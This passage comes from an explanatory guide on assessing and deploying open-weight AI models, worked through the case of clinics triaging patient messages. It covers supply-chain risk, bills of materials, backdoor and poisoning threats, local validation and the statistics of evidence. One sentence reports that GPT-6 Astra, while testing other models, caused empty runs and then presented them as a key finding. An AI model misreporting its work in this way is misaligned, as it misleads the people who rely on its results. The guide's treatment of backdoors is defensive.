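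Likelihood is harder to judge because none of the 36 entries includes it. An adopter can estimate some likelihoods from past incidents, such as the two LiteLLM attacks of 2026. Nobody has a comparable record of backdoors in base models, so an adopter should rate that likelihood "unknown". Rating it "low" because nobody has found one would assume, without enough evidence, that such backdoors are rare.

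Organisations often rate likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. A fault that slightly delays the queue every week (5 × 1) then gets the same score as one that kills a patient once in several decades (1 × 5). Keeping the two ratings separate is safer because whoever decides can see which risks could be severe.

Some controls, such as locked package versions, make a supply-chain compromise less likely, and others, such as restricted credentials, limit the damage if one occurs. Whoever accepts the remaining risk needs the authority to stop the deployment. That person should not be the technician who ran the checks, because people are poor judges of gaps in their own work.

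### Surveys are weak evidence of likelihood

Surveys published by security companies are weak evidence for the missing likelihoods. These companies sell protection against the threats they ask about, and people who have had an incident may be more likely to respond. A term like "AI-related breach" can cover anything from a stolen model to an employee pasting a document into a chatbot. Respondents also cannot report poisoning they never noticed.

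Official guidance from ASD's ACSC also cites a survey in which most organisations had suffered AI-related data leaks, and other research in which several had been victims of data poisoning. The ACSC names neither source in the text, so readers cannot easily check whom the researchers asked or what they counted.

A survey can also be too small to support firm conclusions. Plexal and GCSCC report that 78% of participants had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, but only 18 people from 13 organisations completed the survey, so 78% is 14 people. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true share could be from about 55% to 91%. They answered before a workshop on AI supply chains, which probably attracted people already worried about the subject.

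### What official guidance leaves to judgment

The official and industry guidance is more specific about what to do than about how much is enough.

| Source | What it recommends | What it leaves to the adopter |
|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC | An AIBOM and an SBOM, a register of approved model versions, checks on suppliers and an incident plan | Which measures to take first |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Controls for each threat, and no deployment without proper provenance documentation | How likely each threat is, and what counts as "proper" |
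| Plexal and GCSCC | A shared map of the supply chain's layers and grey zones | How to rate the risks on the map |

Some discretion is sensible because a hospital and a games company face different harms. But two organisations could follow the same guidance and reach opposite decisions about the same model, so a buyer can learn little from a supplier's claim to have followed it.

An adopter also has to judge the advice on mitigations. ASD's ACSC suggests that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model can reduce some poisoning. None of these methods reliably removes a backdoor, so an adopter should not lower a model's risk rating just because someone has used them. Plexal and GCSCC include AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) among their mitigations for backdoors, but an AIBOM can show only who had the opportunity to plant a backdoor, not whether anyone did.

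### What a bill of materials contains

CycloneDX and SPDX are the most widely used formats for SBOMs, and both now cover AI models. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* illustrates its format with an invented text-to-speech model. The record gives the model's publisher, name and version, identifies its base model in a field called "ancestors", and links to a separate entry for the training data. It also lists an error rate of 3.2% on general English (confidence interval 3.0% to 3.5%) and includes a warning that the model does much worse in other languages. If real records were this complete, an adopter could learn a model's lineage, data and tested domain from one file.

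According to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, an SPDX record must give the supplier, version, download location, purpose and release time. The domain, performance metrics, safety-risk rating and degree of autonomy are optional. For each AI package, SPDX's AI Profile also requires exactly one declared licence, which the publisher states, and exactly one concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies. A careful author could use the two fields to show that an uploader had wrongly relabelled a Llama 3 model as Apache-2.0.

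In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. These elements supplement those for software in general, for which the current US reference is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 list has seven groups of elements, which cover the record itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. It includes a hash for each model and a description of the model's lineage. The performance group includes uptime and resistance to attack, but not accuracy at the model's task.

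The working group also considered including a system's level of autonomy, which would help readers judge how much damage a compromise could do, but decided not to make it a separate element. Adopters should still add it, because the same model is far more dangerous if nobody reviews its decisions.

### How complete and accurate the records are

An adopter that receives no AIBOM can generate one with a tool. As *ES-Trace* (2026) points out, these tools usually draw on the model card's metadata, so they repeat its gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured those gaps by generating records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool from the security organisation OWASP, which scores each record out of 100:

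score = *P* × Σ *Wᵢ* × (fields filled in category *i* / all fields in category *i*)

Here *Wᵢ* is the category's weight and *P* is a penalty for missing important fields.

| Category | Weight | Average result | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| Basic identity | 20 | 81.75% | 71.5% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 6% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 50% |

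The average score was 54.3, which makes the records look about half complete. But a record with the lowest result in every category and a 5% penalty would still score

0.95 × (20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5) ≈ 46.6

which was the lowest score in the study. The average model earned only about eight points more than that.

A filled field can also be useless. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 (0.2%) had one that was more than a placeholder. Only four records listed a domain and none listed a degree of autonomy, although an adopter needs both to decide how to use a model. None listed an intended use either, but model cards often describe one, so the tool probably failed to extract some of what publishers had written. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may have affected the results.

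Other tests suggest that a record's quality depends on who makes it. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports that automatic collection filled 40% of the fields for third-party models. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that reads a project's code and documentation. Its developers rated 91% of the 124 fields it generated as perfect or good, but they tested only eight projects. An adopter also seldom has the code behind someone else's model.

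These ratings also don't account for dishonest developers. *AIBoMGen* (2026) warns that people can edit declared information by hand, so its accuracy depends on the developer's honesty. The AIBoMGen tool generates and signs the record during training, but this helps only if whoever trains the model uses the tool.

Records of ordinary software packages have a longer history but are also unreliable. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 software projects. On average, the tools agreed on between 7.84% and 12.77% of the packages in a project, depending on the programming language, and they identified package licences with less than 20% accuracy. The main problems remained when the researchers repeated the test a year later with newer versions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that tools can write the same dependency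 in different ways, so the low agreement doesn't mean that nine in ten entries are wrong.

Some failures are easy to prevent. *Mind the Gap* tested tools on JavaScript and Rust projects and found that two common ones, Trivy and Syft, produce an empty SBOM if there is no lock file. An adopter should create the lock file first and treat an empty SBOM as an error. It should also check that the SBOM includes versions, because a team that knows it has LiteLLM but not which version cannot tell whether it installed the malware. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found that GitHub's automatic SBOMs report versions inconsistently and lack supplier information.

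An accurate record helps only if someone uses it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises connecting the record to security advisories and to tools that look for known flaws.

### How a score can hide a failed check

An adopter can combine its findings by adding up points or by setting gates, which are checks a model must pass however well it does on the others. With points, for example, an organisation might score models out of 100 and approve any that reach 70.

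| Criterion | Maximum | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 35 | 35 | 7 |
| Licence | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Malware scan | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Signature from the expected publisher | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Recent maintenance | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 67 |

The organisation approves model A without proof of who released its files, and rejects model B, whose publisher it has verified. Model A's good documentation has made up for its missing signature. An attacker could exploit this, since the model card copied for the fake Privacy Filter would have received most of the 35 points, and copying it was much easier than forging OpenAI's signature would have been.

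Giving the signature more weight helps only up to a point. If the pass mark is *T*, a missing item makes a model fail by itself only if the item is worth more than 100 − *T* points. With a pass mark of 70, that means more than 30 points, so no more than three items can be decisive. For *n* decisive items, the organisation needs

*T* > 100 × (1 − 1/*n*)

With six essential checks, the pass mark has to be above 83 so that a model can't pass overall after failing one of them. The organisation might as well require the model to pass every check, which is easier to understand.

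The OWASP score has the same weakness when adopters use it to measure risk. The tool deducts 10% when two or three critical fields are missing, but nothing when only one is. Many of the 269 models that tied for the highest score, 68.7, were quantized copies in GGUF format, yet Liu and Tsai found that such copies seldom come with enough information to rebuild them. Erfan and colleagues warn that the score measures documentation, not quality or safety.

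Gates can also reject sound models. If six independent gates each wrongly reject 10% of sound models, only about 53% (0.9⁶) pass all six. A gate that accepted only signed models would exclude most models on Hugging Face. An adopter should therefore use few gates and allow more than one way to pass each. As evidence of a file's origin, for example, it could accept a publisher's signature, a matching hash on the publisher's website, or a download of a pinned revision from an account that the website links to. The last is weaker evidence, so it might justify only a limited use.

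A score is still useful for ranking the models that pass every gate. Among these, better documentation is a good reason to prefer one over another.

### Setting permissions by provenance

A model that is rejected for one use may be suitable for another, because the harm it could do depends on the data and credentials it can access and the actions it can take. If a model of uncertain origin summarises public leaflets on an isolated machine, about the worst it can do is write a misleading summary, which a reader can check against the leaflet. If the same model handles patient records, a hidden fault could expose private information or delay treatment.

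Suppose the clinics' archive holds three years of messages, or about 11 million. Malware that steals a credential for the whole archive can copy all of them. If the credential opens only new messages, the malware can copy about 10,000 a day until somebody notices. Restricting the credential doesn't make the malware any less likely to get in, but it greatly limits the damage.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends letting a model only read information, where possible, and giving each part of a system no more access than it needs. Neither the coalition nor the cyber agencies specify how much access a given level of provenance justifies. An adopter could start with limits like these:

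| What the adopter has established | Data the model may see | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| The file opens safely in isolation, but the maker or base is unknown | Public or invented text | Write text for a person to check, with no credentials or network connection |
| The base and publisher are known, but questions about the training remain | Internal documents without personal details | Draft or sort documents, with a person checking the results |
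| The fine-tuner has answered those questions, and tests found no backdoor | Patients' messages | Flag messages, while a nurse promptly reads every one |
| There is also strong reason to trust everyone who trained or handled the weights | Patients' messages | Let some messages wait, if accuracy tests support it |

These are upper limits, and tests of the model's performance can narrow the permitted use further.

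The limits work best when software enforces them. Staff in a hurry can forget a rule against giving the model patient records, so it is safer to run the model on a machine that has no access to them. The limits should also cover how people use the model's output. Because of subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's text should not get wider permissions than its source.

### The clinics' risk register

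Suppose the 20 clinics have confirmed that their model derives from Qwen and that no law or contract forbids using it. They have quantized their own copy of the fine-tuner's pinned but unsigned weights. The scans and trigger tests found nothing suspicious, and the fine-tuner has answered the clinics' questions about the training data.

The clinics rate each threat as if there were no controls. A "low" likelihood means they don't expect the event within ten years, "medium" means it could happen once in that time, and "high" means it will probably happen more than once. A "serious" consequence is a leak of patients' messages, and a "severe" one is harm to a patient.

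| Component and threat | Likelihood | Consequence | Controls | What remains | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: poisoned examples create a backdoor | Unknown | Severe | Questions to the fine-tuner; trigger tests; nurses read every message | A trigger that nobody tested | Medical director |
| Model: a thief replaced the fine-tuner's weights before the download | Low | Severe | Test of the base model; trigger tests; nurses read every message | No signature to confirm who uploaded the weights | Medical director |
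| Software: a package release contains malware | Medium | Serious | Lock file; three-day wait; outgoing traffic only to approved addresses | Malware that stays hidden for longer | Chief executive |
| Infrastructure: someone steals the messaging credential | Medium | Serious | Credential that expires quickly and opens only new messages | A leak of recent messages | Chief executive |
| Hardware: a clinic's machine fails | High | Minor | Nurses read every message | Slower sorting that day | Clinic manager |
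| Third-party services: the messaging supplier changes its system and the flags stop | Medium | Minor | Alert when no flags arrive; nurses read every message | Slower sorting until someone repairs the link | Clinic manager |

The nurses' reading of the messages is a control in four of the six rows. If the clinics let unflagged messages wait, they would weaken that control in all four rows, so they would have to repeat the assessment first.

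The medical director and chief executive approve the model for accuracy tests on patients' messages, in which it has no effect on care. If it passes, the clinics may use its flags to reorder a queue that nurses read promptly and in full. They may not let unflagged messages wait, because the weights are unsigned and the tests cannot rule out a backdoor. The approval has four conditions:

- It covers one model file and one version of the inference engine, which the clinics identify by hash and version number.
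- The limits on credentials, network traffic and the model's answers stay in place.
- It expires after six months, or earlier if the clinics change the file or engine, learn of a relevant flaw, or become subject to a new legal restriction.
- Any clinic manager can switch off the flags immediately without asking permission.

The clinics keep the register with their bill of materials and fill in the domain and autonomy fields, which generated records almost always lack. Under domain, they write that nobody has yet tested the model on their patients' messages. Under autonomy, they write that the model may reorder the queue but a nurse reads every message.

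## Establishing the domain in which the model works

According to the clinics' register, nobody has tested the model on their patients' messages. The fine-tuner may have published good results, but those could come from exam questions or from a hospital with very different patients. To tell whether such results apply to them, or to design their own test, the clinics first have to write down what they want the model to do, for whom and under what conditions.

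### Describing the domain

A useful description covers at least six things. The clinics' version could look like this:

| Part of the domain | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Flagging messages that need a clinician's reply within two hours | Diagnosis, advice, writing replies |
| Population | Registered patients aged 18 or over | Children |
| Language | English and Spanish | Every other language |
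| Input type | Typed messages of up to 500 words | Photographs, voice recordings, attachments |
| Operating conditions | Opening hours, with the approved model file and engine | Nights, weekends, any other file or engine |
| People who act on the output | Trained nurses, who read every message promptly | Receptionists, patients, software that replies automatically |

People often forget the last row, but a flag has no effect until someone acts on it, and a receptionist may act on it differently from a nurse. Limits are also more useful if someone can check them. Software can count words or detect an attachment, but nobody can enforce a rule that the model should receive only "ordinary" messages.

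### Model cards, self-driving cars and EU law

Model cards were meant to supply some of this information. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018), which proposed them, asks developers to state a model's main intended uses, its intended users and the uses that are out of scope. One of the paper's examples rules out text shorter than 100 tokens. The clinics would need to know about such a limit because many patients write only a sentence or two.

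Model cards are often vague about where a model can be used. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) quotes the card for Falcon-180B, a large open-weight model. The card lists production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope, which leaves the adopter to work out where the model is safe to use. *Building Trust* (2024) notes that intended-use statements cover who will use a model and for what, but not how. It proposes a separate field for problems that the developer does not intend to fix, such as prompt injection.

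Engineers of self-driving cars use a stricter description, called the operational design domain. The standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including the type of road, the place, the weather and the time of day. Under the standard, a system at automation Level 3 prompts the human driver to take over when it is about to leave its domain, while a system at Level 4 has to bring the car to a safe condition by itself.

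This is the best pattern for the clinics to copy, because it makes them decide in advance what happens to a message outside the domain. It is harder to apply to text than to driving, because while a car can detect rain, software cannot reliably recognise a message that differs in some important way from the test messages.

The EU AI Act attaches legal consequences to a similar description. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

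Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, which include risk management and technical documentation. This also applies to general-purpose systems. The original provider must normally supply information to help the deployer, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A deployer that ignores such a statement may therefore have to meet the provider's duties without that help.

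The Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. If a European clinic rented a general writing assistant and used it to decide which patients needed emergency care, the clinic would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. A clinic that builds its own system around downloaded weights may be the provider from the start. A lawyer would need to judge whether sorting patients' messages counts as emergency triage.

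### Epic's sepsis model

A model that works in one hospital may do much worse at the same task in another. The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, so an early warning could be very valuable. In 2018 Epic, an electronic health records company, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

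*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) independently tested the model's scores against patient outcomes in 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give and below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right, as *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also recounts. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

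A model's performance at one hospital also does not show how well it works at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later validations of the same model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One possible reason for the poor results is that the model treated antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion without giving any useful warning. Epic addressed this and other problems in a second version, released in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.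 To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Patients without sepsis correctly left unflagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
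| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site, and Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within the range that the independent researchers found. But a particular hospital could not tell from those figures what to expect. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients but still needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

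The 60% also leaves out patients whom the model could not score in time. It gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30.1% of sepsis patients met the criteria before it could score them. If they count as missed, the share of cases caught there falls to

0.60 × (1 − 0.301) ≈ 42%

Other biases may have made the model look better than it was. It was already sending alerts during the study, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

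Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally, but many US hospitals use such tools without doing so. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### When benchmark scores and real work disagree

Published results for language models mostly come from benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on this index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) compared the two models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

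The percentages refer to items on a marking scheme. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the tasks include graphic design and planning research, and the markers apply the same standards to models as to people. A model that scores 65% may have passed the easy items, so the score does not mean it can do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

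A review of 445 language-model benchmarks suggests why an index can miss such differences. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% relied partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

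Test questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic simple, so a good score does not show that a model can handle the awkward numbers in real problems. Medical exam questions have a similar weakness as a test of a model for the clinics. They are clearly written and contain the facts needed for an answer, whereas a worried patient may ramble or leave out the most important symptom.

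The review's percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately, and it covers conference papers only up to 2024. It also does not prove why Astra and Fable differed on Epoch's tasks. Those tasks come from a single employer, so they cannot show which model would sort patients' messages better, but they show that a tie on an index is a poor reason to treat two models as interchangeable.

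### People who use the answers

Even a model that gives good answers may not help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), an Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used any other source they liked.

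| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using a language model chose the right action no more often than the control group and were worse at naming conditions. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the gap to incomplete exchanges of information and people's difficulty using the models' suggestions. The models' own mistakes also mattered, especially for the choice of action, which the models got wrong over 40% of the time even on their own.

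Medical training may not solve the problem. The same paper describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which 50 doctors reasoned about diagnoses. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their performance, although the model did well on its own. The trial was small and could have missed a modest benefit.

The Oxford study used invented cases and models that are now old, so its exact figures may not apply to current models. The clinics' system is also simpler, because patients don't hold a conversation with the model. But the study gives the clinics good reason to test the nurses and the model together. For example, nurses may start to ignore the model's flags if most of them are wrong.

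### Why rare urgent messages produce so many false flags

Like a malware scanner, a model that looks for something rare can be accurate and still raise mostly false flags. Suppose the fine-tuner tested the model on messages to an urgent-care service, 10% of which were urgent. The model flagged 90% of the urgent messages (its sensitivity) and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). If *p* is the proportion of messages that are urgent, the share of flags that are right is

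(0.90 × *p*) / (0.90 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*))

At the clinics, only 2% of messages are urgent. The table shows what the same model would do with 10,000 messages in each setting.

| | 10% urgent | 2% urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Urgent messages missed | 100 | 20 |
| Other messages flagged | 450 | 490 |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 27% |
| Unflagged messages that are urgent | 1.2% | 0.2% |

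In the second column, the model is no worse at recognising urgent messages, but nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong. Each clinic would get about 34 flags a day, of which nine would be right. To make 67% of the flags right without missing more urgent messages, the model would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

Whether 27% is acceptable depends on what people do when a message is flagged. If the flag only moves the message up a queue that nurses read promptly and in full, a false flag does little harm. If a nurse phones the patient at once after every flag, each clinic would make about 25 unnecessary calls a day.

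The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, and the sepsis results are good reason to doubt that. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, yet a higher share of its flags were right, because the model wrongly flagged far fewer of its patients. The clinics therefore have to measure sensitivity and specificity on their own messages, because putting their own 2% into the formula isn't enough.

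### Whether a general-purpose model has a domain

A sceptic might object that this suits a sepsis model but not a language model. People use the same language model to write code, summarise contracts and sort messages, so no developer can list every use in advance, let alone test them all. A model that does well on thousands of varied tasks also seems more likely to cope with a new task than a model built for a single purpose. Some evidence supports this view. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on three broad benchmarks of digital work to correlate with real usefulness.

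Broad ability is a good reason to shortlist a model, but that ability can be uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but three points behind on software engineering. Brand and Burnham warn that the benchmark tasks are too self-contained to show that a model can do a whole job.

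The clinics need to define a domain only for their own system, not for everything the model can do. The system has a fixed prompt, one kind of input and two permitted answers. These limits are as easy to write down for a general-purpose model as for a specialised one.

A model's domain is harder to establish when staff can ask a chat assistant anything they like, because no test can represent all their future questions. An organisation can still approve a list of tasks it has tested, such as summarising meeting notes, and require a person to check everything else. Staff will sometimes ignore the list, so this gives weaker protection than software that accepts only certain inputs. An organisation that cannot describe even roughly what people will use an assistant for has little basis for letting them act on its answers unchecked.

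### Testing the model on the clinics' messages

Local validation means testing a model on data from the place where an organisation intends to use it. For the clinics, this is also external validation, provided that none of their messages went into building the model. They follow five steps:

1. **Sample from the intended setting.** They draw past messages at random from all 20 clinics and from every season, and keep the spelling mistakes. It is tempting to save effort by collecting equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent messages, but then about 95% of the flags would appear to be right, instead of 27%. The clinics also set these messages aside until the prompt is final. If they adjusted the prompt to fix errors on the test messages, the score would be too optimistic.
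2. **Label the messages independently.** Two clinicians apply the same written definition of "urgent" without seeing the model's answers or each other's, and a third settles disagreements. They judge the message itself and not what staff did at the time, because old records would repeat any mistakes staff had made. The sepsis researchers had this problem, since their definition left out patients whom nobody had treated for an infection.
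3. **Run the system as it will run in daily use.** The file, engine, template and prompt all stay the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes one open-weight model that scored around 80% on a science test through some hosting companies and below 40% through others.
4. **Report the results by subgroup.** The clinics work out sensitivity and specificity separately for each language, age group and clinic, and for short and long messages.
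5. **Decide which messages should bypass the model.** Software sends anything outside the written domain straight to a nurse, including attachments, messages from children and languages that the clinics haven't tested. The clinics report how many messages this affects and how many of them are urgent, so that a good score on the remaining messages doesn't hide a large group that the model never handles.

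The second step needs care because most messages are plainly not urgent, so clinicians can agree on nearly all messages and still disagree about many of the urgent ones. Suppose two clinicians each mark 200 of 10,000 messages as urgent and agree on 98.5% of the total. Only 125 messages were marked urgent by both. If clinicians disagree this often, the clinics should improve their definition of "urgent" before they blame the model for errors.

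Results by subgroup can reveal a serious fault that an average hides. Suppose 180 of the 200 urgent messages are in English and 20 are in Spanish. If the model flags 171 of the English messages and 9 of the Spanish ones, its overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity is 95% in English and only 45% in Spanish. A subgroup with 20 urgent messages gives only a rough estimate, so the clinics need to work out how many more to label before relying on that estimate.

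The clinics then test the model with nurses. They give some nurses an invented queue with flags and others the same queue without flags, and measure how long each urgent message waits. The flags are useful only if urgent messages reach a nurse sooner and the nurses don't become careless with unflagged messages.

If the model does badly on Spanish messages, the clinics may still be able to use it by removing Spanish from the domain and sending those messages to nurses unsorted. But if flagged English messages then move ahead of the Spanish ones, Spanish-speaking patients may wait longer than they did before the clinics had a model. To prevent this, the clinics would have to assign a separate nurse to the unsorted messages or place them at the front of the queue.

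## Working out how much evidence a wide deployment needs

Suppose one of the 20 clinics tries the model for two days. The clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 are urgent, and the model flags all 20. This is encouraging for one clinic whose nurses read every message anyway, but it is weak evidence for a group that receives 200 urgent messages a day. A model that misses one urgent message in ten still has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of flagging all 20.

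### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose the model misses each urgent message with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it flags all *n* urgent messages in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. A common convention is to rule out any miss rate that would make a perfect score less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

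Statisticians call this the 95% upper confidence limit. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Urgent messages tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Misses a day at that rate, one clinic | Misses a day at that rate, 20 clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1.4 | 28 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.1 | 2 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.2 |

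The true miss rate may be zero, but the two-day trial cannot rule out 28 misses a day across the group. The clinics would have to label about 15,000 messages to find 299 urgent ones.

Good models often fail a test that allows no misses. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the clinics' 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of flagging all 299 urgent messages. The clinics can instead plan a larger test that allows a few misses. One miss in 473 urgent messages also rules out a rate of 1%, as do two in 628. They have to choose the size beforehand, unless they use methods designed for repeated checks during a rollout. If they kept adding messages until the result looked good, they would accept a bad model more than 5% of the time.

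The upper limit also depends on whether misses are counted as a share of all messages or only of urgent ones. The clinic could report that it tested 1,000 messages without a miss, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% of all messages. That sounds much lower than 13.9% of urgent messages, but both come to roughly 30 misses a day across the group, because only 20 of the 1,000 messages were urgent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends stating the users, the unit, the failures that count and the required confidence. In one of Zhao's examples, a customer-support model is acceptable only if the 95% upper limit on serious failures is below 2.5% of billing conversations. A test of 119 billing conversations without a serious failure would meet that standard.

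Zhao also distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often faults cause failures. In a study of large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Finding 100 such faults is little help in estimating how often a user will see a failure. For the same reason, the clinics cannot count the obvious emergencies they invented for their trigger tests towards the 299.

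### More uses, sites, autonomy and harm

A deployment can grow in four ways, and each affects the amount of evidence differently. If *N* is the number of urgent messages a day, *u* the chance that nobody catches a miss in time, and *h* the chance that an uncaught miss seriously harms a patient, then

expected serious harms a day = *N* × *p* × *u* × *h*

At a miss rate of 1%, one clinic has a miss about every ten days and the group has two a day. The chance of at least one miss in a day is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the miss rate and *N* is the number of uses that day. This chance is about 10% for the clinic and 87% for the group.

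More sites usually mean more uses, but they can also change *p* if the new clinics have different patients.

More autonomy increases *u*. Suppose nurses read every message promptly and catch 95% of the model's misses in time. The group's two misses a day then leave one uncaught miss every ten days. If unflagged messages wait until it is too late to help, both misses a day go uncaught, 20 times as many. To make up for this, the model would need a miss rate of 0.05%. Showing that would take 5,990 urgent messages without a miss, or about a month of the group's urgent messages.

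More severe consequences increase *h*. If one uncaught miss in 50 causes serious harm, the group would expect one serious harm every 500 days with the nurses' checks and one every 25 days without them. If the clinics used the same model to sort appointment requests, *h* would be close to zero and they could accept a much weaker test.

### Why 300 messages can count as 176

Messages from the same clinic tend to resemble each other because they come from the same neighbourhood, and some come from the same patients. If the model handles one well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each extra message adds less information than one from a new clinic.

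The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinics. If a test includes *m* urgent messages from each clinic and *n* in total, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent messages. With 15 urgent messages from each of 20 clinics and a ρ of 0.05, the denominator is 1.7, and 300 messages count as about 176. If the model misses none of them, the upper limit is 1.7% instead of 1%.

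This discount applies when the 20 clinics represent other clinics, such as when a neighbouring group of 200 wants to use the model. If only the average across these 20 clinics matters, and each contributed equally to the test, differences between them do not weaken the result. The test messages still have to be typical of those in the coming months.

For a prediction about other clinics, it is better to test at more sites than to take more messages from each. With 20 clinics and a ρ of 0.05, the effective number of messages cannot exceed 20/0.05 = 400, even if each clinic supplies a million. If all 300 messages come from one clinic, the formula gives about 19. Even that is a guess, because ρ depends on how much clinics differ, which can't be measured at only one. It can't be measured from a test with no misses either, so the clinics would have to estimate ρ from how much the rate of something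 more frequent, such as false flags, varies between sites.

### Requirements that testing cannot reach

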